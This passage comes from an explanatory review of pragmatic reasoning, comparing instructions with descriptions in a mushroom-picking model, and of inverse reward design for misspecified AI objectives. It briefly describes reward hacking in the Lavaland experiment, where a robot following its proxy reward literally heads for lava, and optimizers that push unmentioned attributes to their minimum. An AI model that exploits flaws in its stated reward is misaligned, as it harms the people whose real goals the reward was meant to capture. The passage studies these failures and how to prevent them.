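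Sumers and colleagues ran the nearly perfect speaker on every patch, with horizons (H) from 1 to 10. Some speakers could use only instructions, some only descriptions, and some both. With H = 1, speakers using instructions earned an average of 1.75 points, the highest possible. Those using descriptions did nearly as well, because a single feature is often enough to pick out the best of three mushrooms. At longer horizons, descriptions did better, and speakers who could use both ended up using only descriptions. In the earlier version's simulations, this happened once H was above 2.

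Instructions lose their advantage quickly because each mushroom grows in only a third of the patches. An instruction to take a mushroom worth v points therefore earns an average of just v/4 in later patches. Naming the best mushroom in the present patch earns an average of 1.75 points now but only 0.44 in each later patch, while saying "Green is +2" earns an average of 1.28 both now and later. With H = 2, the instruction already averages less than the description, at 1.09 points per patch compared with 1.28.

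An instruction can also do harm in later patches. Of the 28 patches with a spotted red mushroom, 13 also have a spotted or solid green one, which is worth more, but the literal listener still takes the spotted red one. This listener does not consider that the guide might have been talking about only one patch.

Speakers who could only give instructions remained biased towards the present patch even at H = 10. The best instruction for later use, "take the spotted green one", is worth only 0.75 points per later patch, so the reward from the present patch still affects their choice. Speakers who could only give descriptions showed little of this bias.

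When Sumers and colleagues repeated the simulation with other patch sizes, speakers gave more instructions as the number of options increased. An instruction can identify the best mushroom even when all nine are present, while a description often can't. For example, "Green is +2" leaves the picker choosing among three green mushrooms and earning about 2 points, whereas "take the spotted green one" would earn 3.

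Larger patches also help instructions generalize, because the named mushroom is more likely to turn up again. With n options per patch, an instruction to take a mushroom worth v earns v(n − 1)/8 in an average later patch, which is a quarter of v with three options, half of v with five, and all of v with nine. If every patch held all nine mushrooms, "take the spotted green one" would be the best advice at every horizon. This advantage depends on there being only nine kinds of mushroom. If an agent sees 200 flights instead of three, naming a flight becomes more useful for the current booking but hardly helps with later ones, because the same flight probably won't be listed next month.

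The simulated instructions are also as narrow as possible, since each names a single kind of mushroom. If the guide could say "take a green one if there is one", the picker would earn 1.29 points per patch, slightly more than after "green is +2". "The cheapest" is a similarly broad instruction that can guide many bookings. How well an utterance generalizes therefore depends largely on how many situations its wording covers. Instructions did badly in the simulations partly because Sumers and colleagues included only narrow ones. They suggest studying instructions at different levels of abstraction in future work.

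### What the assumptions hide

The formula assumes that each later patch is drawn independently of the present patch and of what the listener has picked. H therefore stands for both the number of choices ahead and how much they differ. If every later patch were identical to the present one, the future utility would equal the present utility, and the instruction would be best however large H was. A traveller who books the same weekly train ten times makes ten choices but may need to give only one instruction. The assumption also rules out choices that affect later ones, such as picking the last good mushroom in a wood or taking a flight that makes a later connection impossible. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would require a model of planning.

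The formula also treats the speaker as knowing how likely each later patch is, so it doesn't account for a guide who has the wrong forest in mind. Such a guide can give true, well-chosen advice that turns out to be useless. If no green mushrooms grew where the picker was going, "green is +2" would leave the picker choosing at random and earning an average of −1 per patch, while "blue is −2" would raise that to −0.11. But being able to talk about absent options is also an advantage of language. Sumers and colleagues point out that a speaker can warn of rare or hazardous things the listener has never encountered, such as poisonous mushrooms.

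The model's speaker has to trade off present against future rewards because it gets just one short utterance to serve both. In the example patch, a real guide would say something like "take the spotted red one here, and after that remember that green is +2". If the picker limits the instruction to this patch, that earns 1.00 now and 1.28 in each later patch, which beats any one of the model's 39 messages at every horizon above 1. This guide doesn't need to exaggerate at H = 2 or give up the present patch at H = 10. The guide also tells the picker how far the instruction reaches by saying "here", which none of those messages can do. Further conversation would also help, since a picker who could phone the guide at each patch would need advice for only one choice at a time.

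Finally, speaker and listener agree exactly on what the words mean. "Spotted is +1" gives a feature and a number, but people usually say something like "the spotted ones are nice". The listener then has to work out how nice they are and how many of them the remark applies to.

### Generic sentences

Sentences such as "spotted mushrooms are nice" are called generics because they describe a kind of thing rather than a particular example. Habituals, such as "John runs", generalize about events in a similar way. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) says that such sentences let people pass on knowledge that extends beyond the present context, so they are a natural choice for a speaker with a long horizon.

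Their meaning is hard to pin down. "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" doesn't, although each fits about half of all robins. Tessler and Goodman propose that a generic is true when the property's prevalence p, the chance that the next example will have it, is above some threshold θ. The listener doesn't know the threshold and infers it together with the prevalence:

L(p, θ | u) ∝ [p > θ] · P(θ) · P(p)

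The square brackets equal 1 if p is above θ and 0 otherwise. If every value of p and θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, hearing the generic raises the listener's average estimate of p from 1/2 to 2/3. Prior knowledge changes the result. A listener learns almost nothing from "Robins are female", for example, if she already knows that nearly every kind of animal is about half female.

For habituals, p is how often the person does something. One of Tessler and Goodman's experiments tested whether habituals describe the past or predict the future. Participants read, for example, that John had smoked three times in the past month. Some also read that he had quit yesterday, and others that he had just bought a pack. One group of 120 predicted how often he would smoke in the next month, and another of 150 judged whether "John smokes cigarettes" was true. Across 21 kinds of event, the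 estimated rate of agreement was 85% with no extra news, 90% with news that made the event more likely, and 29% with news that made it less likely. The model explained 93% of the variation in agreement when it used the predicted frequencies, and 3% when it used the past frequencies.

The size of that gap is partly due to the design. The past frequency was the same whatever the news, so it couldn't explain any difference the news made. But the result shows that people who accept a generalization commit themselves to a claim about what will happen next. It doesn't show that speakers use more generalizations when more choices lie ahead, because participants judged sentences rather than choosing what to say.

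### Teaching for later use

In *Natural pedagogy*, Csibra and Gergely (2009) propose that human communication is adapted for passing on generic knowledge and that infants are biased to interpret what adults show them as generalizable. If someone points at two aeroplanes and says "aeroplanes fly", the listener learns about aeroplanes in general. In the horizon model's terms, a listener with this bias assumes by default that H is large.

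Csibra and Gergely review a study in which 18-month-olds saw someone express a liking or dislike for an object. The children tended to expect other people to feel the same way if the person had addressed them directly, but treated it as that person's own taste if the person wasn't communicating with them. This supports the idea that being addressed makes children generalize more. But generalizing from a preference can be a mistake, since a traveller who tells her agent "the cheapest" is expressing her own taste, and perhaps only for today.

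Csibra and Gergely accept that people also communicate about particular events, so the dispute is over which function came first. A reply in Cognition and Culture's *Pedagogy Week* contrasts natural pedagogy with Michael Tomasello's account, in which communication evolved to help people share information about what they were doing together. Anthropologists have reported that small-scale societies do very little active teaching, which would be surprising if teaching were a human adaptation. Csibra and Gergely answer that the same researchers describe adults demonstrating skills to children, and that what those societies mostly lack is verbal explanation.

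Children also adapt their teaching to what a learner needs. Gweon, Chu and Schulz (2014), in *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, gave 48 children aged four to six a toy with two blocks, two mats and two lights. The block determined which light came on, and the mat made no difference. One mat was next to the child, and the other about six feet away behind a table. The children then demonstrated the toy to an Elmo puppet, who wanted either to see the lights or to learn how the toy worked.

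Children could show the lights using only the nearby mat, but they had to go to the far one to show that the mats didn't matter. Among children whose puppet wanted to understand the toy, 54.2% provided enough evidence to work out what controlled the lights, compared with 16.6% of the others. They also used the far mat more often (4.88 times against 1.42), while the difference for the near mat wasn't statistically significant.

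Of these studies, this one comes closest to the choice between an instruction and a description, because the child could satisfy a present wish or give the learner something more general. The children also made more effort for the general lesson, and the horizon formula leaves out effort. However, the experimenter told them whether to "show" or to "teach", so they didn't have to decide which to do from the number of choices ahead. Each group had only 24 children.

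What is worth teaching depends partly on whether the learner can explore alone. Stanford News (2019) describes research led by Hyowon Gweon and published with Sophie Bridgers and Julian Jara-Ettinger in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Children aged five to seven preferred to teach things that would be rewarding for the learner and hard to discover alone. *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach* reports the same pattern in an experiment where children chose which of two toys to teach. A model that maximized the learner's rewards minus the effort of discovery predicted their choices.

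The mushroom speaker doesn't make this comparison, because its listener never learns from tasting. If green mushrooms were obviously delicious and blue ones caused illness only the next day, a thoughtful guide might warn about the blue ones, even if the picker had ten patches ahead. Sumers and colleagues cite work by Bridgers and colleagues as a reason to add the learner's own exploration to the model.

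General lessons can have a drawback too. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching helps children quickly learn what they are taught but also limits the range of hypotheses they consider. The literal listener in the mushroom world avoids this problem because it remains completely open-minded about the other five features after hearing "green is +2". But a real learner may take the guide's silence about spots to mean that spots aren't worth knowing about.

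## What goes wrong when a request is read as the whole of what the user wants?

A guide in a patch of three red mushrooms tells a picker that "spotted is +1". The remark is true and immediately useful, because it usually leads the literal listener to the spotted mushroom, the best of the three. In the next patch, the picker finds a solid green mushroom (worth 2), a striped green one (1) and a spotted blue one (−1). The guide has gone, and all the picker knows is what spots are worth, so it expects 1 point from the spotted mushroom and 0 from each of the others. With the choice rule that Sumers and colleagues give this listener,

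P(spotted blue) = exp(3 · 1) / (exp(3 · 1) + exp(0) + exp(0)) = 20.09 / 22.09 = 0.91

expected reward = 0.909 · (−1) + 0.045 · 2 + 0.045 · 1 = −0.77

A picker who chose at random without any advice would average (2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.67 points, so the true remark made the listener 1.44 points worse off.

The listener does better than random in 44 of the 84 patches, the same in 27 and worse in 13. It averages 0.56 points across all of them, well above the random picker's average of zero. It does worse than random exactly when the spotted mushrooms in a patch are worth less, on average, than the others, and this patch is the worst of those 13. An instruction would have done no harm here, because a literal listener told to "take the spotted red one" would have found no such mushroom and picked at random.

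### Two readings of silence

The colours can have an expected value of zero for two reasons. The *complete-reward reading* assumes that only the mentioned features matter, so it gives every unmentioned feature a weight of exactly zero. The literal listener instead treats the unmentioned weights as unknown, so blue might be worth anything from −2 to +2, with an average of zero.

| Mushroom | True value | Value if unmentioned weights are zero | Value if unmentioned weights are unknown |
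|---|---|---|---|
| Solid green | 2 | 0 | −4 to 4 |
| Striped green | 1 | 0 | −4 to 4 |
| Spotted blue | −1 | 1 | −1 to 3 |

A risk-neutral agent, which maximizes average reward, makes the same choices on either view because the averages are the same. The two views lead to different behavior once the agent can do something other than pick an option.

Suppose the agent can walk past the patch for 0 points. On the complete-reward reading, the spotted blue mushroom is certainly worth 1, so the agent has no reason to leave it. An agent that treats blue as unknown and wants to avoid the worst outcome will walk on, because the mushroom might be worth −1.

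Or suppose the agent can phone the guide and ask what green is worth. If the answer is +2, which it considers a one-in-five chance, it will switch to a green mushroom and expect 1 point more. Any other answer gives it no reason to switch. Asking gains it 0.2 points on average, so it should call if the call takes away fewer points than that. An agent that is sure green is worth zero would never call. Here the guide would answer +2, and an agent that always takes the best-looking mushroom would go from −1 to an average of 1.5.

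The two views also differ in what the agent can learn from a mistake. If the agent eats the spotted blue mushroom and gets −1 instead of +1, it can work out that blue is worth −2 and avoid it from then on, provided it had treated the value of blue as unknown. If it was certain that blue is worth zero, it can only conclude that the guide was wrong about spots.

Sumers and colleagues tested how much an agent that keeps learning for itself benefits from advice. The agent used Thompson sampling. It drew one reward function at random from its current beliefs, acted as if it were true, and updated on the result. Without advice, it fell a total of 12.14 points short of the best possible score over 25 choices. When it started from a literal interpretation of advice that real people had given, it fell 10.23 points short. The agent could still correct itself because this interpretation did not fix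 the weights of unmentioned features at zero. If it had, every reward function the agent drew would have given those features zero weight.

### Features that cancel

The all-red patch couldn't have taught the picker anything about colours, just as the nonstop flights revealed nothing about stops. The difference between the scores of two options a and b shows why:

R(a, w) − R(b, w) = Σ_k w_k · (φ_k(a) − φ_k(b))

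If two options have the same value of feature k, the term in brackets is zero and the weight w_k drops out. That removes the weights for red, which all three mushrooms had, and for green and blue, which none had.

Giving an unmentioned feature a weight of zero does no harm until later options differ in that feature, and then the loss depends on how much the feature matters. A picker who knows all three texture values but gives every colour a weight of zero, and always takes the mushroom with the best texture, would average 0.75 points over the 84 patches, when the best possible average is 1.75. A picker who knows the colours but ignores the textures would average 1.50, so ignoring colour loses four times as many points as ignoring texture.

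A mushroom picker can do no worse than the worst mushroom in the patch, but the loss can be much larger when an agent changes the world instead of choosing from a short list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that keeps improving the attributes its user has mentioned, in a world where resources are limited and the user wants more of every attribute. The paper proves that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, so the process wouldn't have settled.

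The final state isn't necessarily bad for the user. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss grows without limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and if some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. In their example, a recommendation system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they specify only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they choose.

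Features that a request does mention can also mislead, because the speaker may value them only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a stated reward that gives a little credit to such an instrumental goal. In its main example, the agent earns more reward by staying at the instrumental goal forever than by moving on to the real one, because reaching the real goal commits it to a long period with little reward.

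### Inverse reward design

A *proxy reward* is a stated reward function that produces good behaviour in the contexts its designer considered but may differ from the true reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a proxy as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition of it.

Their example is Alice, an engineer building a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava. If the robot later encounters lava, her reward function gives it no good reason to go around. But on Alice's lava-free test ground, a reward function with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so leaving out the penalty isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

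Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to the speaker in models of pragmatic language, and the mathematics is similar. Let M be the training environment, w the true weights and w̃ the proxy weights. If the designer gives the robot w̃ and lets it loose in M, its behaviour will have certain feature totals on average, such as the number of steps on grass. Call these totals φ̃(w̃). The designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces scores well by the true weights:

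P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃(w̃))

Here β sets how good the designer is at picking proxies. The numbers in the proxy affect this probability only through the behaviour they lead to in M. The robot then applies Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β · w · φ̃(v)) dv

In the second line, v ranges over every proxy the designer could have written. The normalizing constant Z(w) measures how well all of those proxies would do if w were the truth.

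To see what the constant does, suppose a guide programs a robot to pick mushrooms in a wood where they are all red. He enters the correct texture values and leaves the colours at zero. In a patch with all three red mushrooms, the robot takes the spotted one. To keep Z simple, suppose also that he was choosing among three proxies, one favouring each mushroom, and that β = 3. If the textures are really worth +1, 0 and −1, the probability that he would write the proxy he did is

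exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(0) + exp(−3)) = 20.09 / 21.14 = 0.95

Red's weight multiplies all three terms by the same factor, so it cancels, and green and blue don't appear in the sum. The probability is 0.95 whether blue is worth −2, 0 or +2, so the robot's belief about blue doesn't change. Without Z, the robot would favor reward functions that assign high reward to everything in the wood. Raising red from −2 to +2 would multiply the top of the fraction by exp(12), or about 163,000, even though the robot has no evidence about red. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to a feature everywhere in the training environment doesn't change the robot's conclusions about the weights.

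Z is hard to compute because finding out what the robot would do under each possible proxy requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies, plus the candidate w as one more proxy. The second works out how the robot would behave in training under the stated proxy, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations. The better the designer is assumed to be at choosing rewards, the larger β is.

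### Turning uncertainty into caution

Knowing that blue might be bad isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. If the robot maximizes its expected reward, it uses only the average of each weight, and the average for blue is still zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this throws away the uncertainty they worked to recover. They use a worst-case planner instead, which draws a set of weight lists from the robot's beliefs and picks the path ξ whose lowest score is highest:

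ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w · φ(ξ)

A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at each step, so it can use the worst case for lava at one step and for grass at the next. This version was much more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling explains the difference. The whole-path planner needs a single weight list in its sample that is pessimistic about every terrain at once, while the step-by-step planner needs only one for each terrain.

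The planner also needs something to compare its scores with. Suppose the robot from the all-red wood has reliable values for texture but none for colour. It comes to a patch with a solid red mushroom, a solid green one and a spotted blue one.

| Mushroom | True value | Value by the stated reward | Lowest possible score | Lowest possible score minus that of a spotted red mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
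| Solid red | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Solid green | 2 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Spotted blue | −1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |

By raw scores, the worst-case planner takes the spotted blue mushroom, the same mistake as a robot that believes the stated reward. Any colour could be worth −2, so the planner treats the colours as equally risky and chooses by texture. But the robot knows how to choose among red mushrooms. The last column therefore compares each mushroom with the spotted red one the robot used to pick, under the same weights, and takes the lowest result. A solid red mushroom is worse by just 1 point, whatever red is worth, while a blue one could be worse by 4, so the robot takes the solid red one.

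Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting position, the average features of its behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward the environment offers overall. The training features worked best. They attribute this to how similar their training and test maps were, and expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

This kind of caution depends on having a familiar option to fall back on, so no reference point helps in the patch at the start of this section. With no red mushrooms there, the robot would have to choose between two unfamiliar colours, and it would still take the spotted blue one.

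### The Lavaland experiment

The main test took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid with four kinds of terrain (target, grass, dirt and lava). The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, both for a robot that followed the proxy literally and for robots that used inverse reward design and the worst-case planner.

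Two of the four conditions gave the robot a ready-made indicator for each terrain. In one, the robot could detect lava, but the training maps had none, so the proxy's weight for lava meant nothing. The other tested *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its stated reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized.

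The other two conditions were harder because they had no lava indicator. The robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and each terrain had a different typical pattern. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples turned the 50 numbers into a reward. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

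Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both basic conditions, and it did about as well with the linear formula. Every method performed poorly with the classifier, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The result with the linear formula is the most impressive, since neither the designer nor the robot had a concept of lava. The robot avoided lava cells because many reward functions that fitted the training maps equally well would have assigned those cells different rewards.

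The experiment was limited to a simulated designer, small maps, and a true reward that was a weighted sum of features the robot could observe. The method can't find the true reward if the robot's hypotheses include nothing close to it. The experiment also measured only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how much useful work the robot gave up by being careful.

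### Later work on imperfect rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) combines the method with active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. It also allows the set of possible true rewards to differ from the set of proxies, so a designer can care about something that no available proxy expresses. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) again combines asking questions with acting cautiously, this time by choosing actions whose reward varies little across the reward functions that are still likely.

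Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from every reward function that fits the evidence. According to them, most existing methods pick one of these arbitrarily and act as if it were true. The complete-reward reading does the same thing when it picks zeros. They propose choosing the action that minimizes the worst possible loss:

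x* = argmin_x max_{r ∈ F} L(r, x)

F is the set of reward functions that fit, and L(r, x) is how much the agent would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward function. When the task is to plan, this loss is the *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the best it could have got.

We can try this on the opening patch, where the picker knows only that spotted is +1. The spotted blue mushroom could be worth −1 when a green one is worth 4, for a regret of 5. A green mushroom could be worth −4 when the blue one is worth 3, for a regret of 7. A picker who must choose one mushroom therefore still takes the blue one. But the picker now also knows that this choice could be 5 points short, and Lazzati and Metelli use this number to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task. If it is too high, the agent needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm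 for applying the approach covers only one kind of task, judging how much better one way of behaving is than another.

Other recent work treats stated rewards as imperfect but leaves out which contexts the designer had in mind. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever both models and people are uncertain, rather than trying to recover the true reward. That would help with lava only if some uncertainty about it were detected. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy as an approximation that doesn't depend on the agent's environment once the true reward is fixed. In inverse reward design, the proxy depends on the training environment, and the robot uses that dependence to work out which of the proxy's weights it can trust.

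*RDA* (2026) brings language in, but from the other direction. It defines the task of finding a reward function that makes an agent's learned behaviour match an instruction:

R* = argmax_R S(L(E, R), I)

L(E, R) is the behaviour the agent learns in environment E with reward R, and S scores how well that behaviour fits instruction I. The instruction is the standard of success here, rather than evidence of what someone wants. If it doesn't mention lava, a robot that walks through lava can still get the highest score, unless the scoring method uses knowledge from outside the instruction.

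### Designers and speakers

Inverse reward design assumes that the robot knows the environment the designer wrote the proxy for. This is often reasonable because an engineer's training maps are recorded, although she may have imagined situations she never tested. A listener has much less information. The picker knows which patch the guide was looking at, but not whether he was talking only about that patch.

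If the guide was thinking only of the three red mushrooms, the reasoning about lava applies directly, and his silence about colour is no evidence of whether it matters. If he wanted to prepare the picker for the whole forest, the picker has some reason to think that colour doesn't matter much. With these weights, "green is +2" earns the picker more than twice as much per patch as "spotted is +1", so a guide who cared that much about colour would be unlikely to talk about spots instead. In that case, the complete-reward reading would be closer to the truth.

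Sumers and colleagues show that if the listener knows the speaker's horizon, pragmatic inference from an utterance is equivalent to inverse reward design. In conversation, speakers usually don't state their horizon, and a listener who assumes the wrong one will misinterpret what the speaker leaves unmentioned.

### Does caution make an agent useless?

A cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their own planner would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the patch with one mushroom of each colour, the cautious robot took the solid red one and left a solid green one worth 2 points more.

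Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a user who wants the best worst-case guarantee should switch the agent off immediately and get nothing from it. An agent that runs for even a moment might gain a tiny amount of a mentioned attribute while destroying a huge amount of an unmentioned one.

In the mushroom example, a milder form of caution lowers the score. Suppose two pickers both know what each texture is worth. One gives every colour a weight of zero, and the other takes a red mushroom whenever the patch has one, as the worst-case planner would. Over the 84 patches, the first averages 0.75 points and the second 0.35. The cautious picker takes far fewer blue mushrooms (10 on average, against 28), but it also misses as many green ones, and a green mushroom gains as many points as a blue one loses. The cautious picker would do better if blue were worth less than about −3.9. So the case for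 caution depends on unfamiliar things doing more harm than good, which is a fair assumption about lava but much less so about an airline the user hasn't flown with.

Better prior knowledge would help. The planner is cautious about colours because it treats +2 and −2 as equally possible and plans for the worst. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over reward functions. A travel agent that starts with ordinary expectations about passengers doesn't have to treat every new feature of a flight as potentially disastrous.

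Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to avoid the failure they describe. First, the agent can leave unmentioned attributes as it found them, so that any gain on the mentioned ones is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and unknown. Second, the user can keep updating the request. If the agent never wastes resources and doesn't change things too quickly, she can keep directing it to whatever she cares about most at the moment, and each small step leaves her better off. In their model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

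Asking a question is a simple form of such interaction, and it does better than caution in the mushroom world. If the picker who knows the textures asks what green is worth and hears "+2", its average rises from 0.75 to 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with badly specified goals. An agent will ask them only if it still treats the unmentioned weights as unknown, and each question takes some of the time the user was trying to save by delegating the choice.

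## Can a listener work out how far ahead the speaker was thinking?

A picker who hears "spotted is +1" learns from the words what spots are worth. The guide's horizon determines how much the picker can also learn from the guide's silence about colour. Sumers and colleagues describe three kinds of pragmatic listener that deal with this differently.

### Known, assumed and inferred horizons

The *known-horizon listener* has been told H, the number of choices the speaker wants to guide. It runs the speaker model backwards:

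L(w | s, u, H) ∝ S(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

Here w is a possible list of weights, s is the patch in front of the listener, u is the utterance, and H is the speaker's horizon. S(u | w, s, H) is the probability that a speaker with weights w and horizon H would choose u. It is proportional to exp(β_S · U), where U averages the reward in the present patch with the reward in later ones and β_S sets how reliably the speaker picks the best message. Sumers and colleagues treat this listener as a theoretical ideal because people rarely announce their horizon.

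The *assumed-horizon listener* uses the same formula with a fixed guess in place of H. If it assumes H = 1, it treats the utterance as evidence about the options in the patch and little else. If it assumes a long horizon, it infers more from what the speaker left out.

The *latent-horizon listener* treats the horizon as one more unknown:

L(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

P(H) is the listener's prior belief about the horizon. For every combination of weights and horizon, the listener works out how likely the speaker would have been to say u, then adds up the results over the horizons. The answer is an average of what the known-horizon listener would conclude at each horizon, weighted by the probability of that horizon given the utterance. The same calculation also gives the listener an estimate of the horizon.

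### Two hypotheses about one guide

The full calculation involves 15,625 reward functions, but a constructed example with two shows how it works. The patch again holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one. Under the first hypothesis, all the features have their true values from the nine-mushroom table. Under the second, spotted is worth +1 and every other feature is worth zero, which is what the complete-reward reading of "spotted is +1" would give. The guide's horizon is either 1 or 10. The picker starts by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely and the two horizons as equally likely, and takes β_S to be 3.

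The guide can send four messages. Suppose he is looking ten choices ahead. If all the features matter, the instruction is worth 0.325 points per choice, "spotted is +1" is worth 0.583, "blue is −2" is worth 0.913 and "green is +2" is worth 1.083. The probability that he talks about spots is therefore

exp(3 · 0.583) / (exp(3 · 0.325) + exp(3 · 0.583) + exp(3 · 0.913) + exp(3 · 1.083)) = 5.76 / 49.60 = 0.116

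If only spots matter, the same four messages are worth 0.550, 0.728, 0.350 and 0.333, and the probability rises to 0.452. The other entries in this table come from the same formula.

| Message | All features matter, H = 1 | Only spots matter, H = 1 | All features matter, H = 10 | Only spots matter, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
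| "Blue is −2" | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| "Green is +2" | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Now the guide says "spotted is +1". If the picker knows that H = 10, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.452 / (0.452 + 0.116) = 0.80 that only spots matter. A guide who was thinking ten patches ahead and cared strongly about colour would have mentioned green or blue 83% of the time, so not mentioning either is evidence that only spots matter.

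If the picker knows that H = 1, the probability is only 0.55. It is slightly above one half because a description leaves the literal listener a small chance of taking the striped blue mushroom. Taking it loses 3 points if all the features matter and none if only spots do, so a guide who cares only about spots is a little more willing to give a description where an instruction would be safer.

A picker who has to infer the horizon ends up in between, at 0.67. The picker learns little about the horizon from this message, because both kinds of guide say it about equally often. The next table gives the conclusions for all four messages.

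| Message | Probability that H = 1 | Only spots matter, if H = 1 | Only spots matter, if H = 10 | Only spots matter, H inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| "Green is +2" | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The instruction is much better evidence about the horizon than about colour. Only a guide who was thinking of the present patch would be likely to give it, so the picker assigns a probability of 0.77 to H = 1 and concludes almost nothing about colour. "Green is +2" is equally clear evidence of a longer horizon, because there are no green mushrooms in the patch.

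These differences can change what the picker does. Take the patch from the previous section, with a solid green mushroom (worth 2), a striped green one (1) and a spotted blue one (−1), and let q be the picker's probability that only spots matter. The picker expects 2(1 − q) points from the solid green mushroom and q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from the spotted blue one, so the blue one looks better when q is above 0.75. After "spotted is +1", a picker who assumes H = 10 has q above 0.75 and repeats the earlier mistake of taking the blue mushroom, while a picker who infers the horizon has q below 0.75 and takes the solid green one.

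The latent-horizon listener would also take the blue mushroom if the picker had been 90% sure from the start that the guide was looking ten choices ahead, since q would then be 0.77. The same happens if the picker overrates the guide's skill. With β_S = 10, q rises to 0.92, because the picker thinks such a reliable guide would almost never waste a message on spots. Inferring the horizon helps the listener when the utterance gives evidence about it. Otherwise, the answer depends on the prior.

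### What happens when the listener assumes too much

In their earlier version of the model, Sumers and colleagues simulated this mistake over all 84 patches. The speaker had a horizon of 1, and the listener assumed a horizon between 1 and 10. When the listener assumed the correct horizon, pragmatic inference raised its reward in later patches and helped most with short-horizon speakers, who aren't trying to say anything general. But when the listener assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had, it overgeneralized and did worse than the literal listener.

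The latent-horizon listener avoided that loss. Its prior gave equal weight to horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, and its inferences were more conservative than those of a listener given the speaker's horizon.

In the two-hypothesis example, a picker that wrongly assumes H = 10 and hears "take the spotted red one" becomes 83% sure that colour doesn't matter. It reasons that a guide with ten patches in mind would have talked about colour if colour mattered, but this guide had only one patch in mind. The literal listener never considers what else the guide might have said, so it can't be misled this way.

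The simulation tested only one direction of error. It also used a nearly perfect speaker (β_S = 10), which strengthens every inference from silence, including the wrong ones.

### Is it safer to assume that people aren't teaching?

Milli and Dragan (2019) had already warned about this kind of mistake in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* They study a robot that learns an objective by watching a person act. A *literal* person pursues the objective, while a *pedagogic* person acts so as to teach it. The robot is also literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching. Even their literal robot reasons about why the person acted, so it is more sophisticated than the literal listener in the mushroom world.

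In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but isn't sure about the grass. If the grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot concludes that the grass is off limits with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, while a pedagogic robot becomes certain of it, which is a mistake if the person was just walking home.

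Milli and Dragan prove that the two possible mismatches aren't equally bad. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff the two share, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

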